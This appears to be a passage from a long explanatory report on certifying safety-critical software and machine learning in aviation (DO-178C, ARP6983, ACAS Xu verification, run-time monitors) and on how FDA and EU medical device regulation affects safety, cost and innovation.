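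The Warsaw accident also shows how a guard against one worst case can remove a function needed in another. Heimdahl and colleagues point out that the engineers had rightly identified reverse thrust in flight as a hazard, and the software prevented it. But the crew could not override the software when they needed to stop. The hard decision was whether the pilots or the computer should have the final say, and checking the code could not settle it. Holloway and Graydon reached a similar conclusion about DO-178C in general. When they reconstructed its argument for safety, they found that it relies heavily on the system requirements and on a separate safety process that the guidelines don't cover.

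Pilots have also compensated for faulty software. In 2005, the instruments on a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur indicated that it was both going too fast and close to stalling. A sensor had failed, and the unit that used it had recorded the failure, but a software flaw kept the unit from rechecking the sensor after a restart. The aircraft climbed 2,000 feet against the pilot's intentions before the crew regained control and returned to Perth. Daniels worries that the good record partly reflects pilots' ability to step in, and sees growing evidence that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails. If so, the same software could have a worse record in the future.

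Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining credit belongs to the standard. Rushby thinks that its requirements are sound and that developers follow them diligently, but he thinks it also helps that few companies build aircraft systems, that most have long experience, and that investigators study every accident and incident for lessons. He worries about outsourcing to firms without that experience. The National Research Council suggested that strict standards may improve safety largely by creating a safety culture. Heimdahl and colleagues reply that DO-178B instead reflects a culture the industry already had. If the culture came first, another industry that copied the standard without it could pay to meet every objective and get much less safety in return.

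One expensive certification in computer security achieved little. The National Research Council describes how Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, at the highest level that commercial products usually seek. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. For the next version, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft examined likely attacks during development and used tools to search the code for errors. Even before any evaluation, Server 2003 had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities. The Windows 2000 evaluators had concentrated on whether the product had the right security features, while attackers looked for mistakes anywhere in the code. One member of the Council's committee took part in this work at Microsoft, so the comparison isn't entirely independent.

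The Council judged the avionics record good but said evidence that certification is effective was hard to find. It saw no proof that any particular process in DO-178B was necessary or worth its cost. Daniels, who works in the industry, agrees that no public data show which objectives matter, or even what defect rate is achieved at level A.

The little evidence available casts doubt on the benefit of the higher levels. Andy German analysed avionics software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, using tools that examine code without running it. He found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B. The programming language seemed to matter more. Programs in C, a general-purpose language, had consistently high rates, while those in SPARK, a language designed for safety-critical work, had about one anomaly per 250 lines. The Council concluded that MC/DC,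 the main difference between the two levels in DO-178B, did not noticeably improve the chance of finding the serious defects that remained.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. An anomaly in the code doesn't necessarily cause a failure in flight, and one aircraft's software is a small sample. Level A programs may also have been harder to write, so an equal rate of anomalies could mean the extra checking worked. But if level A removed a large share of the defects that level B leaves behind, German should probably have seen some sign of it. His finding doesn't show that level B is no better than level C or D, where the differences in required work are much larger.

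Daniels proposes an experiment to measure what each certification level adds. One team would take existing open-source software and verify it to level D. Another would verify the same software to level C, then do the additional work for levels B and A in turn. The experiment would compare the defects found at each level with the effort spent. It would be cheap compared with a certification project, and the results could support cutting some objectives or keeping them. Daniels warns that without such data, firms trying to save money could drop the activity that prevents accidents.

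The Council wanted developers to make explicit claims about dependability and support them with evidence, including formal proofs where possible. Heimdahl and colleagues dismissed its report as too narrow to guide certification. They objected that it gave no cost data for formal methods, and that proofs mainly show that code matches its requirements, while most of the serious mistakes are in the requirements themselves. After comparing DO-178B with standards from other industries, they found no better replacement and no evidence that aviation needed a radical change. Their later recommendation to use formal verification more widely was consistent with this, because it would help developers meet the existing standard at lower cost.

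### Ground proximity warning

Certification has allowed software that makes flying much safer. For decades, disoriented crews flew working aircraft into the ground or mountains. According to Rushby, such crashes once caused half of all aviation deaths. Older warning devices measured the height directly below the aircraft, so they gave little notice of steep terrain ahead. Enhanced ground proximity warning systems compare the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the terrain and alert the pilots while they still have time to climb.

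Rushby calls this the most significant recent improvement in aircraft safety and says it has largely eliminated such crashes, but he gives no figures to separate its effect from that of better training and navigation. Four years earlier, the National Research Council also said that software could prevent these crashes, but it still listed them as the leading cause of death on commercial jets. Aircraft without the new equipment would have contributed to that total.

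Certification levels depend on how much harm a failure could do, not on how much good the function does. If a warning system fails silently, the pilots still have their instruments and can fly as they did before. Its software can therefore meet a lower level than flight control software, even though the system may save more lives. It must still be reliable, because pilots who hear too many false alarms may ignore a real one.

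People can also die when a warning system fails. In 1997 a Korean Air 747 crashed on its approach to Guam, killing more than 200 people. A ground system should have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, but someone had configured it wrongly. The Council thought a correct configuration would almost certainly have prevented the crash. It also pointed out that US law gives companies a reason to be more cautious about new safety systems than the risks justify, because a company is less likely to be sued for withholding a system that would have saved lives than for selling one that injures someone.

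## Machine learning and the designs that guarantees exclude

A terrain warning system suits DO-178C because engineers can write down exactly when it must sound an alarm. Nobody can write similar rules for recognising a runway in a camera image, so engineers use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. The usual design is a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple calculating units called neurons. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers used in those calculations, until the network's answers match the examples well. The resulting network may do the job better than any program people could write by hand, but its developers can't produce much of the evidence that DO-178C requires.

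### Why a network does not fit the standard

Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. In the thrust reverser program, a reviewer can point to the line that checks for weight on the wheels. A neural network's code only multiplies, adds and applies a few fixed functions. The network's behaviour depends on what may be millions of numerical weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret these weights, so engineers can't link a requirement to any of them.

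Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Every input passes through the whole network, so a single test can give 100% coverage. In the reverser program, a gap in coverage exposed a missing requirement or a stray branch, but there would be no gap in coverage for a network that had learned to find runways by the colour of the grass beside them.

Machine learning is hard to guarantee because nobody has specified the right answer for most inputs. The training data take the place of detailed requirements, and they may leave out fog, snow or a runway with worn markings. Flawed requirements already cause nearly all flight software failures, and machine learning moves the requirements into a data set that reviewers can't read line by line. People often blame randomness instead. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic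 qualities" in *WG-114*, its outline of a committee's work. Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree, and they are right about networks whose weights no longer change, because the same input gives the same answer, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

### A standard that stops at level C

EUROCAE and SAE International, a US engineering standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write guidelines for machine learning in aviation. The committee planned to publish a first report on the gaps in existing standards within six months. SAE issued it in April 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The report concluded that the traditional methods were not enough on their own.

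The new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, has taken much longer. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, an SAE ballot ending in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a public consultation that August, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

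When it appears, the first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example, and only if the network stops learning before it enters service. The standard will not cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, until the second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish a study in June 2027 of what the standard lacks for that method.

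The limit on software levels excludes more. Developers can use the standard only up to level C, so it doesn't cover functions that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B, however well the network performs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on initial guidance for those levels. So a network might advise a pilot under the new standard but could not steer an aircraft where a mistake would be catastrophic.

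EASA has taken the same position and will initially accept only networks below level B that learned offline from labelled examples. In November 2025 it published its first proposed AI rules, which are general, and a second proposal will apply them to particular parts of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. In June 2026 EASA also published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

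EASA (2026) states that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but also acknowledges that some AI applications could improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. These two statements conflict when a network would prevent accidents but its developers can't show that it meets the usual standard. Rejecting the network upholds the standard, but the accidents it would have prevented still happen.

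The FAA began with individual products. In an early case, Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, replaced a slow algorithm for recommending cruise altitudes with a small neural network. The pilot can ignore the network's advice, so the function is only level D. Collins described the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations. The FAA made no allowance for the network being only one component of a larger system.

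The FAA also objects that the draft standard focuses on how developers build a network rather than on how the finished network behaves. It wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. These would give more direct evidence about safety than a record of a well-run process. But a measured error rate is still a test result, and testing alone can't show that a system meets the target for catastrophic failures. Neither the committee's approach nor the FAA's is yet sufficient for level A. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report, concludes that both assurance methods and certification processes need significant advances.

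Bezzecchi and colleagues worry most about having to certify the same network twice, under different rules in the US and Europe. They expect the extra cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether, but they give no figures, and they work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which would bear that cost. Their list of what passengers and crews could lose is more persuasive. It includes finding casualties in poor visibility and detecting unexpected obstacles near a helicopter.

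### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

Mathematical proof could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers have tried it most often on ACAS Xu, a system under development that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in tables. The tables exceed 2 GB, which is too much for older avionics computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). A set of 45 neural networks can approximate them in about 3 MB. Aircraft with those older computers could not use the system without a way to show that the networks are safe.

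The networks are tiny by current standards. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, which give the distance between the aircraft, their relative angles and their speeds. Each network outputs one of five instructions, such as a strong left turn or no turn.

Early proofs dealt with one instruction at a time. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes ten properties that researchers commonly check, each requiring every input in a certain region to produce an acceptable output. Under one, the system must command a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions, though 52 of those proofs ruled out only particular wrong answers.

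But an aircraft can follow a series of individually sensible instructions into a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore checked the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Bak and Tran rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs, and ran the networks on each one. They started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier situations in which the networks would have given the instruction that led to the later one. If a chain of these situations reached back to a point where the aircraft were still out of the system's range, about 18.5 km apart, the system could allow a collision. If every chain ended before that, the system was safe.

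Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. Their program still found near-collisions, usually in less than a minute. These also occurred with the original networks when the researchers removed the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already clear of the other's path when the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so the fault may lie in the original tables.

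The proof that the rounded version is safe covers cases where the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It checked 3.7 million cases and took only 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about 68 processor-hours. But those speeds are roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, and an airliner cruises at about 900 km/h. The system is supposed to work from 100 feet per second upwards, so a guarantee restricted to the proven range would exclude almost every aircraft that needs it.

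The failed proof was probably more useful than the successful one, even though it produced no guarantee for the system as a whole. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random encounters between aircraft at different starting altitudes, which produced only about seven near-collisions. The aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those near-collisions, but the backward search found one in which it flew at 964 feet per second. The search also gave engineers specific faults to investigate, such as a sudden change of instruction when the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°.

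### Why proofs get harder for larger networks

Bak and Tran's method works on a network of any size because it only has to run the network, but the network must have few inputs. An image of 128 black-or-white pixels has 2¹²⁸ possible versions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is more than any computer could try.

Verifiers for image networks instead calculate the range of outputs a network can produce for a whole set of inputs. They start with a range for each pixel and work out, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the network gives the right answer for every input in the set.

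These ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons pass on the same number, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two ranges separately gets a range from −1 to 1. Better verifiers track such connections. Where that isn't enough, they split the problem into cases, for example one where a certain neuron is on and one where it is off. Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 neurons that could be either on or off can produce about a million.

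Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on networks with up to 138 million weights. The largest network takes a photograph of 150,528 values as input. Including a network of that size in the competition is much easier than proving something important about it, and some of the tasks on this network allow only one pixel to change. The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many weights.

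The competition's transformers, a more complicated design that most current language models also use, are far smaller. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify. These networks sort small photographs from a set called CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats and ships, and get only about 60% right even on unaltered images. Good networks get well over 95% right on the same set.

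Designers have also simplified the input. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, examines a network that uses a camera to work out how far an aircraft is from the centre of the runway after landing. The researchers who built the network reduced each picture from 128 × 256 pixels to 8 × 16, or from 32,768 values to 128, so that they could check the network with a verifier. Its squared error is four to six times as high at night as in other conditions. The report doesn't test whether a sharper picture would help, and a developer who must keep the picture this small can do little to find out.

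### What proof costs in accuracy

Researchers measure this loss of capability with certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which a network provably answers correctly under every allowed small change to the input. If a network gets 90 of 100 images right, and a verifier can prove for 40 of them that no allowed change would alter the answer, its certified accuracy is 40%. Each of the other 50 correct answers may be vulnerable, or the verifier may have failed to find a proof.

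A network trained in the ordinary way usually has almost no certified accuracy, because an attacker can change its answer by altering pixels too slightly for people to notice. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack the network and train it on the altered images, which makes it much harder to fool but doesn't prove that a better attack would fail. Certified training keeps the verifier's calculated ranges narrow, which makes proofs possible but limits what the network can learn.

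Two studies from 2024 show how much the choice of training method matters on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, used adversarial training, and *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, used certified training. In the table, each colour value can change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

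| Training | Right on unaltered images | Right under the attacks tried | Proved right under any allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 95% | About 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | About 94% | About 74% | No figure |
| Certified | About 53% | At least 35% | About 35% |

A regulator who accepted only proof would have to choose the network that gets 53% right over the one that gets 94% right. The rejected network also does better under attack, as far as anyone can tell. A stronger attack could lower its 74%, but would have to fool it on more than half of the images it still gets right before the certified network did better. A weaker guarantee sacrifices less accuracy. When each value may change by only 2 steps, certified training gives about 80% accuracy on unaltered images and 63% certified accuracy. Later methods may have narrowed the gap.

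Even a proof may not quite apply to the network that runs on the aircraft, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition used to relax the conditions slightly to allow for this. The judges could then, in principle, accept both one verifier's proof that a network had a property and another's counterexample. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output misses the exact conditions by a tiny margin still earns full points, but it doesn't count against another verifier's proof. Answers very close to a boundary can still depend on how a computer rounds.

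The more serious limit is that the proofs cover only barely visible changes to an image, of 8 steps in 255, whereas engineers worry about fog, glare and objects missing from the training data. A certified accuracy of 35% also describes only a particular set of test images. For a new picture taken in flight, a verifier might prove that small changes would not alter the network's answer, but the answer could still be wrong.

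Researchers can prove more about a network when its inputs are physical measurements. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so they could define a collision exactly. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, and one task is to check that the estimate moves in the right direction as sensor readings change. No formula exists for "there is a vehicle on the runway", which is why people want to use machine learning to detect one.

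### Putting a monitor around the network

Engineers can recover some of the lost capability by limiting the effects of a network's errors. They let the network control the aircraft but add a run-time monitor, a simple component that checks the network's behaviour and switches control to an equally simple backup if necessary. The monitor and backup can meet level A by ordinary methods, so in the best case the network needs to meet only a lower level.

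Suppose a network steers an aircraft along the runway after landing. The monitor measures the aircraft's position separately, perhaps from the radio beam that guides instrument landings. Several times a second, it calculates whether the backup could still keep the aircraft on the runway if it took over now. If so, the network keeps control. Once the margin becomes too small, the monitor disconnects the network and the backup steers back towards the centre. The monitor doesn't need to detect whether the network made a mistake or diagnose why.

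The attraction is that the probabilities multiply:

P(catastrophe) = P(network makes a dangerous error) × P(monitor or backup then fails).

If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the protection fails in one such case in 100,000, the combined rate is one in a billion hours. Engineers could support the figure for the network with about 30,000 hours of error-free testing, instead of three billion. But the protection must be that reliable in the conditions that make the network fail. If 1% of the network's errors come from a fault that also disables the monitor, such as a loss of power to both, the combined rate is at least one in a million hours, a thousand times the target.

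Authorities may not give full credit for this arrangement. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not lower a network's level merely because it is part of a larger system. A developer would have to show that the monitor and backup are independent and can handle the network's errors in time.

The monitor must also act early enough. If an aircraft drifts sideways at speed v, the system takes t seconds to detect the problem and hand over, and the backup can slow the drift at a rate a, the distance it needs is

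d = v × t + v² / (2a).

With a drift of 2 metres per second, a delay of one second and a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the backup needs 6 metres to stop the drift. If the aircraft can safely move 15 metres to either side of the centreline, the network can steer within 9 metres of it. A cautious engineer might instead assume a worst-case drift of 4 metres per second at all times. The backup would then need 20 metres, which is more than the runway offers, so the monitor would never let the network steer and the system would gain nothing from the network's abilities.

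A monitor can be less wasteful if it measures the actual drift instead of assuming the worst case, but it is then more complicated and harder to certify. The monitor also has to avoid switching back and forth near the limit, so the backup may need to keep control for some time after the danger has passed.

Being too cautious can also be dangerous. The runway system that Paul and colleagues studied has three cameras, each with its own network and an input filter that rejects unfamiliar images. When a filter rejects an image, that network gives no output. The other two networks can make up for one missing output, but all three cameras look at the same runway, so fog or an unusual surface could make all three filters reject their images together. Paul and colleagues rate the loss of all three outputs as catastrophic, the same rating they give dangerously wrong outputs. An aircraft rolling down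 a runway at high speed still has to be steered, whereas Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser can stop giving advice without endangering anyone.

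## Medical devices: what approval costs and delays do to new products

Medical devices allow a rough comparison of strict and lenient rules, but aviation doesn't, because airlines don't fly the same aircraft under both. The US and the EU have required different evidence for the same devices, and the FDA has moved whole types of device from stricter rules to lighter ones. Economists have used both differences to estimate the costs of review and its benefits to patients.

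### Three classes and two main routes

The FDA sorts devices into several thousand types, such as soft contact lenses for daily wear, and assigns each type to one of three classes. The table includes each class's share of device types, from Rogers (2025), *Regulating the Innovators*.

| Class | Risk | Examples | Usual route to market | Share of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Tongue depressors, elastic bandages | Registration only, for about 90% of types | 41% |
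| II | Moderate | Infusion pumps | Substantial equivalence, or 510(k) | 56% |
| III | High, or not yet well understood | Coronary stents | Premarket approval, with clinical evidence | 2% |

For a Class II device, the manufacturer usually has to show only that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Bench tests, sometimes with a small clinical study, are often enough. This comparison sets no limit on harm, so a flaw in the older device can pass to the newer one. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, a US health advisory body, criticised this route as not enough to ensure safety.

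Premarket approval requires evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials. This evidence falls well short of a worst-case guarantee. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studied coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. By the time the median stent reached the US market, its trials had enrolled 1,313 patients. The 3/T rule for flight hours also applies to patients, so a complication that never occurred in those trials could still have a true rate of 3/1,313, or about one in 440.

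The FDA puts markedly new devices in Class III by default because nobody knows their risks yet. Manufacturers therefore face the strictest evidence requirements when they have the least evidence, although since 1997 they have been able to ask for a lower class.

### What firms say they spend

The most widely quoted cost figures come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), a survey of 204 US companies.

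| Average reported by firms | Substantial equivalence | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, from concept to permission to sell | $31 million | $94 million |
| Part of that cost linked to the FDA | $24 million | $75 million |
| Time from first contact with the FDA | 31 months | 54 months |
| Time from first contact with European authorities | 7 months | 11 months |

The 31-month figure comes from only 15 firms that consulted the FDA before filing. Most firms don't consult it first, and the average time from filing to clearance was 10 months. The FDA's averages were about three months for substantial equivalence and nine for premarket approval. The agency counts only the time after a formal submission, whereas firms also count the earlier discussions and trials.

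Most of the 204 firms were small, early-stage companies with a single product line, and the median firm had 33 employees. Trade associations helped design the survey and sent it to their members, and Makower was a device entrepreneur and investor. PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but not the method. Makower and colleagues acknowledge that firms with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

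The $24 million figure can't be typical of all Class II devices. The FDA cleared about 3,000 products by this route in 2009, so at $24 million each the industry would have spent $72 billion, more than half the value of everything it shipped in 2006. Large firms that get clearance for one minor variation after another must spend far less per product.

The $75 million is more plausible as an average, since the FDA approved only 15 original applications by that route in 2009. But clinical trials are the largest part of that cost, and a careful firm would run some trials anyway because doctors want to know whether a device works. The FDA's requirements therefore add less than $75 million, though how much less is unknown.

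Even a smaller sum can keep a start-up from being funded. Makower and colleagues report that fewer than one in four device start-ups succeed, and that half of reported sales and stock-market listings of such firms bring in less than $100 million. An investor who must first spend $94 million on a Class III device has little reason to back one with a modest market, however useful it would be to patients.

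### Why pioneers wait longer

The first firm to bring a new kind of device to the FDA waits longer for approval than the firms that follow. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied approvals from 1977 to 2007 and found that pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than followers, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found that pioneers were approved faster than followers.

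Stern found that reviewers' need for more time to understand new technology explained little of the delay. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes one of Stern's examples, the implantable defibrillator, which shocks a dangerously irregular heart back into rhythm. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code, its label for a type of device, and the first of those still took longer to approve, although reviewers had known the technology for 15 years.

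The larger problem was that neither side knew what evidence would be enough. After the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would judge the results, later applicants won approval faster. The reduction across nine device types was about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. It ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 for stents that release a drug. Some of the reduction may come from the FDA's experience, since it presumably writes guidance after reviewing a few devices of a type, but the defibrillator example suggests that experience alone doesn't remove the delay.

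Some of the time and money firms spend on review does not make devices safer. A regulator can demand the same evidence and still save firms months by telling them in advance what it requires. Avionics developers who propose an alternative to DO-178C face similar uncertainty about what evidence the regulator will accept.

Small firms seem to avoid being first to market with a new kind of device. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. These figures could understate the discouragement, because approval data leave out firms that gave up before getting approval.

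### When more testing is worth the wait

A delay harms patients only if the new device is better than what they already have, and doctors learn whether it is from trials. Grennan and Town tried to weigh the harm from delay against the value of what trials show, using monthly records of stent purchases from 2004 to 2013 at 372 US hospitals and 416 in five European countries. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certified a stent once its maker had shown that it was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof that it was effective, which usually took a larger trial.

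On average, 39 stents were on the European market at any time, compared with 11 on the American one, although a typical hospital used eight in Europe and five in the US. Four-fifths of the European stents never reached the US, and those that did had reached Europe ten months earlier on average. But Europeans knew less about the stents they were buying. Only a fifth of the products had any published trial, and among those, the median stent entered the European market after a trial of 280 patients.

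Many stents already on sale in Europe were also going through American trials. European hospitals' use of these stents became steadier and rose over time, while their use of other stents did neither. This pattern would be expected if doctors were learning from the trials.

From this pattern Grennan and Town estimated how quickly testing reduces doctors' uncertainty about a new stent's quality. Their estimates imply that after the European tests and T further months of American-style trials, the uncertainty is

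σ = 1 / √(29.2 + 1.61 × T),

on the model's own scale. It starts at 0.19 and falls more slowly with each month. The table shows what this does for patients if the choice of stents and their prices stay the same. The last column is the average amount by which the chosen stent turns out worse than doctors expected, converted into dollars.

| Testing before sale | Uncertainty | Examined patients who get a stent | Shortfall per stent |
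|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| 6 months more | 0.16 | 26.4% | $429 |
| 12 months more | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| 18 months more | 0.13 | 29.0% | $292 |
| 24 months more | 0.12 | 29.7% | $252 |

The first six extra months of trials cut the shortfall by $131 per stent, but months 19 to 24 cut it by only $40. Every extra month also delays patients' access to a new stent and costs its maker about $1.6 million, which may keep some firms out of the market. Grennan and Town found that the total benefit was greatest when trials ran at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. They could not distinguish US policy from this optimum, while Europe could have gained 3% to 7% by testing more.

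Europeans would have benefited 6.4% less from stents if the US had dropped its extra testing, because their doctors learned from American trials. A lenient regulator can therefore look better than it is when a stricter one elsewhere requires the trials that doctors rely on.

These estimates depend on uncertain inputs. The $1.6 million a month comes from the survey by Makower and colleagues, and if firms overstated their costs, the best trial would be longer. The model also ignores inventions that firms never begin because they expect a long trial. Including them would make the best trial shorter. Both regions demanded similar evidence of basic safety, so the comparison measures the value of knowing how well a stent works and can't show what would happen if a regulator stopped checking for dangerous stents.

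Regulators could instead release devices early and learn from their use, but doctors in Europe learned almost nothing this way because no one systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards. Grennan and Town calculate that if such records were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, the total benefit could rise by 15% to 18%. This is a best case because doctors don't assign stents at random, as a trial does. However, wider use could reveal rare problems that a trial would miss.

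### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

By the early 1990s, makers of daily-wear soft contact lenses had been submitting clinical evidence for years. The FDA still took about a decade to announce that it would move these lenses from Class III to Class II, largely because the key data were in manufacturers' confidential applications. Lenses for overnight wear stayed in Class III. The change for daily-wear lenses helped produce a breakthrough in soft lenses, with one patent valued at $930 million.

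Rogers studied this and 11 other moves from Class III to Class II that the FDA made on its own initiative, matching each affected device type with two similar types that the FDA had never reclassified. Patents rose by about 12 a year from a base of eight, or roughly 140%. Submissions of new devices rose by three a year from a base of about one, or 315%. Firms with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Some of these percentages are so large because the starting numbers were tiny. For example, the number of firms submitting their first device rose sevenfold, from about one every 14 years to one every two.

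The effect on safety is less clear than the effect on innovation. Serious adverse events as a whole didn't rise significantly. But in the comparison Rogers prefers, hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each device type, from a base of one every four years. Deaths also rose, though on weaker evidence. More products in use would lead to more reports even if each product were just as safe. Rogers could link too few of these device types to medical procedures to adjust for use, so the results don't show whether the change was harmful.

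Moves from Class II to Class I affected simpler products, such as ventilator tubing and hospital beds. Patenting rose less, and the rise wasn't statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Prices of outpatient procedures using these devices probably fell, but it's uncertain by how much. Rogers reports a fall of 32%, but that figure is in logarithms and converts to about 27%. The estimate rests on only 15 device types, which an AI model matched to procedures. When human coders did the matching, the fall was about 13%.

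Serious adverse events also appeared to fall after these moves, which is the study's most surprising result. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version, Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the estimated drop was larger than the initial number of events. In the 2025 version, hospitalisations fall by 1.8 a year from a base of 0.14. That is possible only because the drop is relative to other devices. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the agency was moving many device types to Class I. Recorded events then rose more among the comparison devices than among the reclassified ones. Fiedler's concern is that two groups can look alike when the database records hardly any events, then diverge for reasons other than reclassification once it records many.

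Rogers replies that serious reports also fell from other sources, which the 1996 change did not affect in the same way. Starting about seven years after the change, recalls of the reclassified devices also dropped to about half the level of the comparison group. This makes a real improvement more likely, but it doesn't fully answer Fiedler's question of why the FDA had put the two groups in different classes.

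Rogers argues that devices became safer with less review mainly because the threat of lawsuits took its place. In the 1990s, courts often protected makers of Class II devices from claims under state law because the products had been through FDA review. Class I devices had no such protection, so a firm whose product moved to Class I had more to lose from injuring someone. Consistent with this explanation, the improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which are less able than small firms to escape a large judgment by going bankrupt.

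In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I, but most of their makers had already lost their protection from lawsuits. Safety did not detectably improve or worsen. This supports the idea that liability caused the earlier improvement. It also suggests that the review had been preventing few injuries from these products, since removing it did no visible harm even without a new threat of lawsuits.

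Rogers's other explanation is that engineers already knew how older devices fail. Once they have written standards that cover those failures, reviewers have little left to find. In the data, reclassification tended to improve safety for older device types and worsen it for newer ones. The estimated age at which the effect switched from harmful to beneficial was about 30 years for moves from Class III to II and 63 years for moves from Class II to I.

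More than 80% of Class III types are now over 30 years old, but that doesn't mean the FDA could safely move them all to a lower class. The break-even ages are imprecise, and a type's age is only a rough guide to how well it is understood. Rogers's results apply to established types that the FDA considered relatively safe for their class, and it may have had good reason to leave the others in Class III. Pacemakers, for example, have been in use since the 1950s, and a faulty one can still kill. Fiedler also doubts that the results for Class III would hold for other devices in the class, though he accepts that reclassification can greatly increase patenting and the entry of new firms.

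### Europe's stricter rules

The EU tightened its rules while the FDA was relaxing some of its own. In 2010, investigators had found that a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and began to apply it in 2021. The regulation requires more clinical evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards and closer supervision of the notified bodies. Manufacturers must also have devices already on the market recertified.

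The notified bodies could not keep up with applications. By October 2022 they had received about 8,100 and issued about 2,000 certificates, according to the European Commission. To avoid shortages in hospitals, the EU postponed the 2024 deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

Some manufacturers have withdrawn products instead of certifying them again. Doctors who treat children with heart defects have reported losing specialised devices in this way. A device that sells a few hundred units a year may never earn back the cost of a new certificate, even if it has worked well for decades. It is hard to say how many withdrawals the regulation caused, because firms also drop old products for ordinary commercial reasons.

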